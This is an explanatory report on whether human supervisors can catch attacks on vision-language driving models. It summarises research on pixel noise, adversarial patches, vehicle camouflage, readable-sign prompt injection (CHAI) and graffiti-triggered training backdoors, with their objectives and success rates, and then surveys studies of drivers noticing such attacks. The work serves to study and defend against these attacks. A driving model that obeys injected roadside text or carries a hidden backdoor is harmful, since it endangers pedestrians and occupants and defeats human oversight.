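# Human oversight as a safeguard for vision-language models in autonomous vehicles

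## Where do vision-language models and people fit in a self-driving car?

An automated vehicle uses sensors, software and motors on the steering and brakes to do some or all of a driver's work. The oldest safeguard on these vehicles is human oversight. A person, in the car or far away, monitors the software or waits for it to ask for help, and can change what the vehicle does while it is driving. Engineers say that this person is "in the loop". The job has become harder since developers began to interpret road scenes with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Researchers have shown that a sign or patch in the scene can make a VLM give a dangerous answer. Deliberately changing what the sensors detect in this way is called a perception attack, and a common response to the threat is that a human will catch the mistake. Whether a human can do so depends first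 on where the model fits in the car's software and where the person is.

### From sensors to steering

The older design splits driving into a chain of steps. Perception software turns camera images, lidar returns (distances measured with laser pulses) and radar echoes into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner picks a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed along it, and a controller turns the trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. Programmers wrote much of this software by hand. This design is convenient to debug because when the car brakes for nothing, an engineer can open the object list and find the object that the software falsely detected.

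Developers have since moved towards training neural networks on the whole task at once, a method called "end-to-end". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, granted that the modular approach was much easier to debug but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". An end-to-end network can still have separate modules, because the term only describes the training, in which errors flow back through every part.

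A VLM brings general knowledge to this chain. It cuts each image into patches, converts each patch into a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors to a language model together with the text of a question or instruction. The language model then answers one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Because it has trained on an enormous range of pictures and text, it can make some sense of a scene nobody wrote a rule for, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crashed vehicle. Understanding AI also notes that answering token by token can take a long and unpredictable time, and that the models place objects imprecisely, overlook some and invent others. Another drawback is that a model able to use any text in the scene can also use text that an attacker put there.

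A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM with an extension that outputs a trajectory or control commands. NVIDIA publishes a family of VLAs called Alpamayo. The first, Alpamayo 1, joins an 8.2-billion-parameter VLM to a 2.3-billion-parameter "action expert", according to NVIDIA. In the later Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA says, the VLM interprets video from up to seven cameras, and the action expert converts the VLM's internal representation into a path. The model can also write out its reasoning in sentences, but because the action expert works from the internal representation, those sentences may not show a supervisor what caused the steering.

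### What runs in cars on the road

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 170 million miles with riders and no driver by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes software with two networks side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly identifies objects and their positions. A slower "Driving VLM", which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model and fine-tuned on its own driving data, uses camera images to handle rare scenes. Both networks feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate onboard validation layer checks that trajectory.

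The full-size networks are too big for the car, so Waymo uses them as teachers to train smaller student networks that reproduce what they do, a technique called distillation. The onboard software mirrors the structure of the large model, so every car presumably runs a smaller model distilled from the Driving VLM.

Waymo illustrates the VLM's contribution with a burning vehicle up ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, so the geometry doesn't rule out driving on, but the VLM provides a signal that sends the car another way. The example also points to a possible weakness, because lidar and radar can establish that a sign is eight metres away but give almost no evidence of whether its text is genuine. If an attack changes a scene's meaning without changing its geometry, the extra sensors help less than their number suggests. Waymo's account doesn't specify how much weight the decoder gives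 the VLM, or whether the validation layer would reject a smooth, collision-free trajectory that is still wrong.

NVIDIA took a different route in DRIVE AV, the software it supplies to Mercedes-Benz for the CLA, a compact saloon. NVIDIA says an end-to-end model does the core driving, with a "parallel classical safety stack" as a guardrail. That second stack would be an independent channel (a sensor and decision path that does not share the attacked input) only if it used something other than the cameras the attacker had fooled. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* lists five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors as well as ten cameras, so the car has the hardware for this, but NVIDIA does not specify which sensors feed which stack.

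Whether a VLA steers the CLA is harder to establish. According to NVIDIA's account of the keynote at the CES trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the CLA as the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo". Kundu, in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut*, repeated the claim and gave a date, the first quarter of 2026. Yet in a press release the same week, NVIDIA (2026) described the Alpamayo models as teacher models for developers to distil, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". The two statements are compatible if "featuring" means that Alpamayo helped to train the software in the car.

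The hardware supports the same conclusion. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter VLA for real-time use on board, only on 10 November 2026. NVIDIA designed it for the DRIVE AGX Thor computer, but the Mercedes test car that La Rocco recalls from the spring in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* had the older DRIVE AGX Orin. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives Alpamayo 2 Edge a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from pixels to trajectory. A car at 100 km/h covers about five metres in that time. VLAs small and fast enough for a car therefore now exist, but the public evidence does not show that one controls the CLA.

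The launch dates conflict as well. *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* (Rivers, 2026) gives late 2026 or early 2027 in its text, despite its headline, while La Rocco wrote in October that the city system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, had already started in North America. Mercedes-Benz gives the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, also reports an early-access programme for selected California owners from December 2026. On the company's dates, ordinary American buyers did not yet have the NVIDIA version in mid-November. Chinese customers had a system of the same name, but Mercedes-Benz developed it with the Chinese company Momenta.

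Research models are further from deployment. DriveLM, which Sima and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a VLM on linked questions about what is in a driving scene, what it will do next, and what the car should do. EMMA, a Waymo prototype from 2024, maps camera data directly to trajectories, and its developers named poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements as obstacles to deployment. A successful attack on such a model reveals a weakness in one component, but doesn't show whether a finished car with lidar and a trajectory check would fail in the same way.

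Results also depend on whether the test was open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the model fixed images or recordings and score its output, which doesn't move the car. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move the vehicle and change what it sees next. NVIDIA ran both on Alpamayo 2 Super. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the closest of the model's six proposed trajectories was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one over 6.4 seconds, according to the AI-generated summary on the company's page. The closed-loop test, on 913 reconstructed scenes in a simulator, revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop measure had missed. An open-loop test of an attack measures how likely the model is to give a wrong answer to a picture, but researchers need a closed-loop test to learn how long the car takes to get into trouble, and so how long a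 person would have to intervene.

### Who must watch and who must respond

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels by how the person and the machine share the driving. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct errors without waiting for a prompt. Rivers notes that General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are all Level 2. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro is also Level 2 and places the same duty on the driver, although Mercedes has called it "Level 2++". La Rocco points out that this is not a standard term.

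At Level 3 the system monitors the road, so the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Mercedes sold such a system, Drive Pilot, which gave the driver ten seconds to take over, according to *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026). In the United States it worked only below 40 mph on certain highways in California and Nevada, by day, in clear weather and behind another car. ArenaEV attributes the suspension of Drive Pilot to high costs and low demand, and WardsAuto adds the difficulty of certifying a Level 3 car state by state.

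At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the system both watches the road and responds, within a fixed area or set of conditions. If it cannot continue, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means automatically putting the car in a safer state, for example by slowing and stopping.

The levels define duties rather than ability. MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system, can drive in central San Francisco, while Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, worked only in traffic jams. For perception attacks, the most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching whether or not the software has detected a problem. From Level 3 upwards, the software normally issues the request for help, and a successful deception tends to cause a silent failure, which is an error the system does not detect and so does not warn about.

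People fill five roles around these systems.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can command | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The road, and symbols for the system's state | Steering, brakes and throttle | At once, if attentive |
| Level 3 driver | Possibly a film or a phone, until the takeover request | The same controls, after looking up and making sense of the scene | Within ten seconds in Drive Pilot |
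| Safety monitor in a test car or early robotaxi | The road, sometimes with a display of the software's output | Everything from the driver's seat; from the passenger seat perhaps only a stop | At once, if attentive and within reach of a control |
| Remote assistant | Camera video and vehicle data over a mobile network | An answer to a question or a suggested path; the vehicle keeps control | Only after a call or alert has reached them, plus the time to understand it |
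| Remote driver | Live video on screens, with some delay | Steering and brakes directly | A driver's reaction plus the network delay, once connected |

The two remote jobs are easy to confuse, but they differ in what the person can do about an attack. A remote assistant helps when the car is stuck or its software is uncertain, but cannot apply the brakes. A remote driver can, but sees the road through cameras and with a delay.

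Journalists' test drives of the Mercedes systems in November 2026 give a fair picture of the first role. The tester for Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* stepped in twice in about an hour. Once, the car pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped bus and had no room to get back in front of it. The other time, the car detected a stop sign that did not exist and gradually stopped in the middle of the street, and the tester tapped the throttle to get it moving again. The tester for Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* had to grab the wheel on the highway when the car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle.

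Nobody was attacking these cars, but the phantom stop sign is the kind of error an attacker would try to cause, and the driver dealt with it easily. However, the drivers were reporters looking for faults on short drives, and Bierenkoven had a company engineer in the next seat. Their experience is good evidence that the controls work for an alert person, but hardly any evidence about an owner in the sixth month of commuting.

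The dashboard offers limited help. Engadget's tester struggled in bright sun to see the symbol change from green hands to grey ones, the cue that he could let go of the wheel. Even when legible, such a symbol only shows which mode the car is in, not whether the software has interpreted a sign correctly.

### The four conditions

For any of these people to stop an attack, four things have to be true:

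1. The person is already watching, or something alerts them.
2. They recognise that what the car is doing, or is about to do, is dangerous.
3. They have time. Takeover time runs from a warning or visible fault to the person's effective control action. Time to hazard runs from the start of the car's wrong behaviour to a dangerous state, such as leaving the lane. Takeover time, plus any delay before the fault becomes visible, must be shorter than time to hazard.
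4. An effective action is available to them, such as a brake, a steering wheel or a stop command that the car will obey.

The person stops an attack only if all four conditions hold, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If, for illustration, each condition held nine times in ten when those before it held, the person would stop about 66% of attacks (0.9⁴).

All four conditions held in the case of the phantom stop sign. The driver was watching, could see that there was no sign, had time to react because the car slowed gradually, and could press the throttle. Suppose instead that a false sign makes a driverless car enter a junction when it should have waited. A remote assistant might recognise the mistake at a glance, but the software has not detected a problem, so it does not call the assistant, and the first condition fails.

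## How can a driving model be made to misread the road?

A false sign can make a driving model give a wrong answer. Researchers have also caused errors by altering the pixels of the camera image, covering billboards and whole cars with computed patterns, and corrupting a model's training so that an ordinary-looking object later triggers a fault. These attacks differ in what a person at the roadside would see, which matters for human oversight because people can't react to a change they can't see.

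| Attack | What a bystander sees | What the attacker must control | Where the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Nothing, because the change is in the camera's data | The image stream inside the car, and a copy of the model or of a similar one | In encoding the image, with the error carried through to the plan |
| Adversarial patch or vehicle camouflage | A strange pattern on a sign, billboard or car | A surface in view, and a model on which to test patterns | In encoding the image, though the damage can be greater in the plan than in object recognition |
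| Physical prompt injection | Readable words | A surface in view, the ability to query the model, and knowledge of its task | In the decision: the model can recognise the hazard and still follow the text |
| Backdoor | Graffiti or another ordinary object | Part of the training data, and later the trigger | In the learned link between scene and answer |

Many of the experiments report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produced the output the attacker wanted. A trial may be a photograph, a frame of simulated video or a whole drive, so two rates of 80% may not be comparable.

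### Pixel noise

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and uses them to calculate how to change each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. Each change is small, but the effects add up because they all favour the same wrong answer. Formally, the attacker looks for a noise pattern δ that maximises log p(y* | x + δ), where x is the image, y* is the wrong answer, and no pixel value changes by more than a fixed limit ε. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either query the model and study its answers, or compute the noise on a different model and hope that it also fools the target.

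Driving adds two complications: people can word the same instruction in many ways, and the view changes as the car moves. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both with ADvLM, a method that optimises one noise pattern over several wordings and frames. With access to DriveLM's weights, the attack lowered that model's overall question-answering score from 56.55 to 39.58. Noise computed on Dolphins, another driving VLM, lowered it only to 49.06. Dolphins' own score fell from 42.63 to 32.99 when the noise was computed on its weights, and to 39.54 when it was computed on DriveLM. For both models, noise computed on the other model caused less than half as large a drop.

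Zhang and colleagues then tested the attack on models that were driving. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, noise more than tripled the measure of collisions with other vehicles for LMDrive, a VLM-based driving agent, from 0.832 to 2.954. A prototype vehicle that took its commands from Dolphins left its route in seven of ten runs under attack and in none of the ten clean runs. Two of the seven deviations produced a warning and a braking response within half a second, while the other five failed silently, at least at first. They also point out that an attacked model's answers can still read fluently, which might delay a driver's suspicion.

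However, the researchers added the noise directly to the camera input while the vehicle was moving. An attacker with that access has already broken into the car and might well have easier ways to crash it. The experiment is good evidence of how a VLM responds to a corrupted image, but it doesn't show that anyone could cause the same failure from outside the car.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, introduced CAD, an attack that needs neither the target model's weights nor any queries to it. They tuned noise so that a publicly available image-matching model would associate the picture with a false but coherent account of the scene, such as one in which a red light is green. The attack lowered the score of Dolphins from 44.88 to 34.67 and that of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o from 47.61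 to 33.90. DriveLM's score fell from 53.55 to 46.32, although its accuracy, one of the five measures behind that score, stayed at exactly 70%.

The attack had a modest effect in closed-loop driving. LMDrive's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 49.29 to 39.99. LMDrive drove poorly even without an attack, completing only about 59% of its routes.

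Calling the noise "invisible" is also generous. Both teams set ε at 0.1. If pixel values run from zero to one, as they usually do, each could shift by a tenth of its full range, which a careful viewer might well notice as grain. But the viewer would need to see the processed camera image, because the road itself looks normal.

### Patches and camouflage

An attacker at the roadside has to place an adversarial patch in the scene. This is a printed or projected pattern optimised to cause a model error. Earlier patches often targeted one function of conventional software. For example, one pattern resembled dirt on the road and misled lane detection. Newer patches target the VLM's driving decision.

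Wang and colleagues dropped the limit on how visible their patterns could be and printed them as patches, which they fixed to a model stop sign and to a small robot acting as an obstacle. Two other small robots, each taking commands from Dolphins, drove three routes three times with the patches and three times without. They completed 13 of the 18 unpatched runs without a collision, but only 2 of the 18 patched runs. One robot drove past the stop sign and the other ran into the obstacle. This is some of the better evidence on patches because the model's decisions controlled a physical vehicle. Still, the robots failed more than a quarter of the unpatched runs, and a car has braking systems and safety checks that this experiment did not include.

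*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks at speeds closer to those on real roads, using the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker could place patches only in existing advertising space. In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h and passes a bus shelter with a patch of about one square metre, meant to make the model recommend driving on towards the pedestrian. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier and passes a patch on a two-metre-wide billboard, meant to make the model recommend turning into the barrier. The attacker could query the models but had no access to their weights, and needed roughly 6,000 queries per patch.

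With a patch, three driving VLMs (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds with frames half a second apart. A filter that only discards momentary glitches would not remove errors that long.

An attacker is unlikely to know which model a passing car uses, so the same group also tried each patch on the other models. The success rates at the crossing, from Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, were:

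| Patch optimised on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

They define the transfer rate as the patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it came from, and report rates of 73% to 91% at the crossing. They give 85% for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, but their definition yields 101% (72.1 divided by 71.7), so the error makes transfer look slightly weaker than it was.

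The team attributes this to weaknesses shared by the models' vision encoders, which convert images into numbers. Dolphins and LeapVAD both have encoders based on CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with descriptions, while OmniDrive uses a variant of CLIP. Yet the LeapVAD patch succeeded more often on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and three models are too few to settle the cause. There is firmer evidence that combining the predictions of several VLMs gives limited protection, since the attack success rate fell by only 8 to 15 percentage points and stayed around 60%. A second VLM looking at the same camera image is therefore a poor independent check.

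The exact numbers warrant caution. Each pairing had five trials per scene, with a single camera. The two papers also report different success rates for OmniDrive at the crossing, 71.8% and 84.4%. Both describe the tests as closed-loop, but they seem to score the models' recommendations for frames of recorded approaches, not what the car did as a result. The patches produced bad advice for most of an approach, but it is unknown how often that advice would have caused a crash.

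An attacker could also cover a whole vehicle in a misleading pattern. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a texture for the entire surface of a simulated car, so that it would work from many directions. When the driving model Dolphins was shown the camouflaged car, it made planning errors in 78% of tests, prediction errors in 56% and perception errors in 28%. A random texture caused no errors. These results suggest that the model could often plan badly even when it described the scene correctly.

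The viewpoints make this result hard to apply to traffic. The simulated camera was five or ten metres from the car and looked down at 22.5 degrees or more, which is closer to the view from a lamp post than from a windscreen. The attack weakened as the angle flattened, and success fell from 78% at five metres to 56% at ten. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works mainly when the attacker has the model's weights.

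### Readable text and the CHAI experiments

A VLM can read, so an attacker may not need a strange pattern. In a physical prompt injection, someone places readable text in the scene and the model treats it as an instruction. The most thorough study of this is *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". It was accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

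The CHAI attacker never touches the vehicle or its software. In this black-box threat model, the attacker can query the VLM in advance and see its outputs, but has no access to its weights, design or training data. A more demanding assumption is that the attacker also knows the task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Those instructions might leak from a product, but a manufacturer could keep them secret.

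An attacker can't know exactly which image the car will process, since that depends on its distance, angle and timing. CHAI therefore searches for one sign that works across many images. If π stands for all the choices about the sign, the objective is to choose π to maximise

Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here Iᵢ is one of the sample images, g adds the sign to it, p is the developer's prompt, f is the VLM and yᵢ is the output the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 whenever the model gives that output. CHAI is distinctive because π includes both the sign's wording and its appearance, so an attacker can find combinations they would miss by choosing the text first and the colours afterwards.

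In a drone test by Burbano and colleagues, tuning a sign across many images made it work more often on new ones. A sign tuned to a single view of a landing site succeeded 84% of the time on that view and 48% on new views. A sign tuned across many views succeeded about 73% of the time on those and 71% on new ones.

For driving, the team took street photographs from a public dataset and asked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL, DriveLM's series of questions. An attack succeeded if the model gave the unsafe command the attacker wanted. Against GPT-4o, the signs succeeded on 81.8% of the images used to design them, compared with about 56% for an earlier method, SceneTAP. The team also tested printed signs on a small robotic car when another robot blocked its way and the right command was to stop.

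| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot's camera, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot's camera, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The GPT-4o results are striking. The InternVL results are much less so, because the model gave the unsafe answer on a third of the new photographs even with no sign present. This is not evidence that InternVL is safer. UC Santa Cruz describes the robot as driving autonomously in a university building, but the percentages appear to come from photographs its camera took under different lighting and from different positions. The one closed-loop test with a reported rate used a simulated drone, which the sign diverted to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

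A small change in a sign's colours can determine whether it misleads a driving model. In one example from the paper, pedestrians were crossing in front of a stationary car. A sign meant to make the car move forward failed, but it succeeded when the same word appeared in a slightly different colour scheme.

A human reader takes in the word on a sign and mostly ignores the colour. A VLM's language model receives numbers that change with the sign's colour and contrast as well as its letters, rather than a word that a separate sign reader delivers the same way every time. Together with the rest of the scene, these numbers set the probability of each possible answer. If "stop" is only slightly more likely than another answer, a small change to the sign can make the other answer more likely. The output also varies between runs on an identical image, so chance may determine the answer when the probabilities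 are close.

The team's ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, fits this account. When the attacker wanted the car to move forward, signs with wording from the search but plain colours, such as black and white, succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-4o. Signs with optimised colours but randomly chosen wording reached 58%, and the full search reached 84%. The researchers do not know why one particular colour works better than another, according to UC Santa Cruz. A developer who tries a few plain signs and sees them fail has very little evidence that the model resists such attacks.

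CHAI also differs from pixel noise in that the model can perceive the scene correctly and still make the wrong decision. In one robot test, GPT-4o's written reasoning identified the robot ahead and the risk of hitting it, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. A display of detected objects would have shown nothing wrong. In another example, the attack's text overrode a real stop sign in the same scene. The team also produced successful signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, partly because an English-speaking passer-by might not recognise them as suspicious.

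Burbano and colleagues compared text with a conventional patch on the drone task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The roadside patches in CARLA succeeded about three times in four, although they took up only 5% to 7% of the image's width at the decision point, probably less than 1% of its area. Both results may be right, because the experiments used different models, tasks and optimisation methods, but neither gives a success rate for patches in general.

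### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker slips altered examples into the training data, and the model learns to give a particular output whenever it encounters a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find the fault.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, built a backdoor that is triggered only when there is graffiti on a wall and the model receives an instruction in a different language from the one that dominated training, such as Chinese instead of English. When they poisoned between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples, the backdoor worked 90% of the time on average in the larger version of DriveVLM and 87% in the smaller one. It almost never activated by accident. The poisoned models scored better than the originals on most measures when given clean inputs, so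 a developer watching for a drop in performance would find nothing wrong.

This graffiti attack is the most innocent-looking of the visible attacks to a passerby, since most people see graffiti every day. It also requires the most from the attacker, who must get into the training process and then have some influence over the language of the instruction. A robotaxi whose software always prompts its model in English would never supply the language half of the trigger. An image generator added the graffiti to existing pictures, so the result doesn't show that paint on a real wall would work.

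### What carries over to production cars

These experiments used simulators, photographs, or vehicles under the researchers' control. They don't show how often anyone attacks cars in traffic, or how often a model's wrong answer would get past the planner and later checks in a finished car.

In one study, VLMs fine-tuned for vehicle perception resisted unseen attacks better than conventional networks did. A separate study simulated attacks meant to hide objects from YOLO, a common conventional object detector, and none achieved a high success rate in dynamic tests, where the viewpoint keeps changing.

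These results conflict less with CHAI and the patch studies than they might seem to. An attack that is new to a model is a different test from one that someone has tuned against that model with thousands of queries. Perception tasks also tend to have narrow answers, such as which sign is ahead, while planning questions leave far more room for text to change the answer. To hide an object, an attacker has to fool the detector in nearly every frame as the car approaches, but a sign can change the car's decision without hiding any objects.

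Extra sensors help in a similar way. If a patch or a sign makes the VLM recommend driving towards a pedestrian, lidar and radar still return echoes from that pedestrian, and a trajectory check that uses them should reject the plan. This would defeat several of the most alarming demonstrations, including the pedestrian crossing in CARLA and the blocked robot in CHAI. It would help much less where the lanes are clear, as in Waymo's example of the burning vehicle. In such cases, a sign might send the car down an empty but closed road, or make it stop in a live lane. LMDrive uses lidar but still had more collisions when noise corrupted its camera images, so lidar protects the car only if the software gives its data enough weight.

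Production models are also harder to practise on. An attacker can query GPT-4o or download Dolphins, but normally can't access a manufacturer's onboard model, so an attack developed on another model would have to transfer. The work on noise suggests that attacks lose much of their effect when transferred, while the work on roadside patches suggests that they keep most of it. However, the patch studies compared open research models of similar size, and attacks might transfer better or worse to a smaller model distilled from a private one.

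Removing a VLM's ability to read would block prompt injection, but the car would lose some of the common sense that developers wanted from the VLM. Burbano and colleagues note that autonomous vehicles already struggle with road workers who use signs to direct traffic. A car that ignored all unfamiliar text would struggle more, and would presumably need to call for human help more often.

On this evidence, attacks that use readable signs are the most likely to succeed against a well-designed car with several sensors, but they are also the most visible to a person at the scene.

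## Can a person tell that the car has been deceived?

A driver can look straight at an attack and see no reason to intervene. To act before the car makes a mistake, the driver has to notice that an object looks odd, predict that the model will misread it, and recognise that the car will then do something dangerous. People are fairly good at spotting odd objects but much worse at predicting the model's mistakes, partly because they judge by what they can see themselves. A stop sign covered in coloured blotches is still plainly a stop sign to a person, who may assume that the car can read it too.

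Psychologists call the knowledge a driver needs "situation awareness". *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. A supervising driver has to apply this to the software as well as the road, and looking through the windscreen does not show how the software has interpreted the road.

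### What car owners made of two attacks

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) surveyed 100 American car owners online for *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*. Each person saw four pictures: a clean stop sign, the same sign with an adversarial pattern on it, a clean road, and a road with a dirty-looking patch that an attacker could use to mislead lane-keeping software. Nobody told them that any picture showed an attack. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they and the AI in an automated vehicle could recognise the sign or the lane lines, and how safely a human driver and the AI would each drive there.

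The owners noticed a difference in the altered pictures, which they rated clearly lower. They also rated the AI below human drivers in general. Yet the AI's average ratings stayed above the midpoint of 4 even for the altered pictures, so people still expected it to cope. They overrated it most on the dirty road. They doubted the AI more than themselves with the altered stop sign, but with the dirty patch they doubted its ability to find the lanes no more than their own.

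Each person then watched one of two simulated drives, about 11 seconds long, and imagined supervising the car. In the dirty-road video, which 43 people saw, the car reaches the patch, swerves left and hits an oncoming truck. In the stop-sign video, which the other 57 saw, the car fails to recognise the altered sign and overshoots it but does not crash. On average, neither group believed an attack had caused what they saw.

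Their written answers explain why. Of the people who saw the crash, 28 blamed some error or confusion in the AI, but several took the patch for ice or water. Of the 57 who saw the stop-sign video, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that the sign was malicious. Even when asked what information would help a driver avoid "the STOP sign violation", 25 people (44%) gave answers suggesting they didn't understand why anyone needed to take over. Zhang, Chen and Xiong point out that human drivers often overshoot stop signs, so the car's behaviour may have looked normal.

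The survey collected ratings and did not test whether drivers would take over. Both groups said they would have taken control, but they said so after watching the whole clip, which for one group included the crash. The size and angle of the sign in the video may also have hidden the alteration, and the two road pictures differed in more than the patch. The survey is therefore good evidence of what drivers expect of the software but weak evidence of what they would do at the wheel.

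### Judging the machine by one's own eyes

Two other surveys suggest that people judge a machine's ability to read a sign by their own. In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022) showed 205 students a normal stop sign and one with a multicoloured adversarial film over it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average agreement that the sign was a stop sign was 4.96 for the normal sign and 4.92 for the altered one. Their agreement that current AI would classify it as a stop sign fell further, from 4.50 to 4.15, but remained high. The researchers who devised the attack had reported that their target classifier identified such signs correctly 0% of the time.

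Students who reported a better understanding of AI in driving systems were no more sceptical about the altered sign. Those who trusted such AI more gave it higher ratings. General familiarity with the technology therefore seems to help little in predicting this kind of failure.

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 11 kinds of road sign and 166 drivers in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*. They used four versions of each image: the original, one with noise nearly invisible to people, one with a visible adversarial pattern, and one with scrambled pixels. The drivers rated themselves and the AI out of 7, and the two ratings together averaged 6.16 for the originals, 6.16 for the nearly invisible noise, 6.15 for the visible pattern and 2.54 for the scrambled images. The gap between the two ratings did not change significantly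 across versions.

The drivers expected the AI to fail only where they would fail themselves, whereas the researchers had expected them to be more suspicious of the attack they could see. The drivers also thought that both they and the AI would recognise signs such as "stop" more reliably than signs with less bearing on safety, although an image classifier is not inherently more reliable on important signs. The survey was long and repetitive, at about 55 minutes, and the scrambled images may have made all the legible ones seem easy by comparison. Its findings are still consistent with those of the other two studies.

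This may not all be overconfidence. The 0% figure comes from attacks on particular classifiers, while the questions in both Garcia surveys were about "current AI technology" in general. A production car might well have read the altered sign correctly, in which case the participants were less wrong than they seem. But UC Irvine (2025) reported that cheap multicoloured stickers made signs undetectable to the software in some autonomous vehicles and made the software in others detect signs that were not there. Confidence in the software is therefore unsafe, but the surveys don't measure how far it exceeds the performance of the cars people drive.

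The best argument for human oversight is that human vision doesn't share the weaknesses that adversarial patterns exploit. In *Crash Course*, a conceptual analysis with no experiment, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) compare human and AI drivers under attack. They argue that at Level 3 an attacker with limited knowledge of the model is easier to detect, so human drivers can take over. This assumes that someone or something has recognised the attack. Because people are hard to fool with these patterns, they have no intuition for when one will fool the car.

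Readable text makes the deception even harder to notice. The surveys used attacks on conventional sign or lane recognition, whereas a VLM can wrongly act on words that a person reads easily. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes an example from the CHAI experiments in which a sign reading "Proceed" could direct a model through a crossing with pedestrians on it. A driver who saw that sign might find it slightly odd or assume it was meant for somebody else. To be alarmed, they would have to know that the car may treat stray text as a command, which ordinary driving doesn't teach.

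### Attacked signs in virtual reality

*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a virtual-reality platform of the same name for testing whether people notice attacks while they supervise a moving car. The participant wears a headset with an eye tracker while the simulated car drives itself at 30 mph through three junctions. The first junction has a normal sign, the second has a dirty one, and the third has one with an adversarial pattern. The car stops at the first two signs and drives past the third unless the participant takes over.

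The study's methods section lists 89 participants, although the introduction gives 60. On the first drive, 37 people (42%) took over at the attacked sign. The researchers then taught them about adversarial attacks, using different example signs, and had them drive again. This time 57 people (64%) took over.

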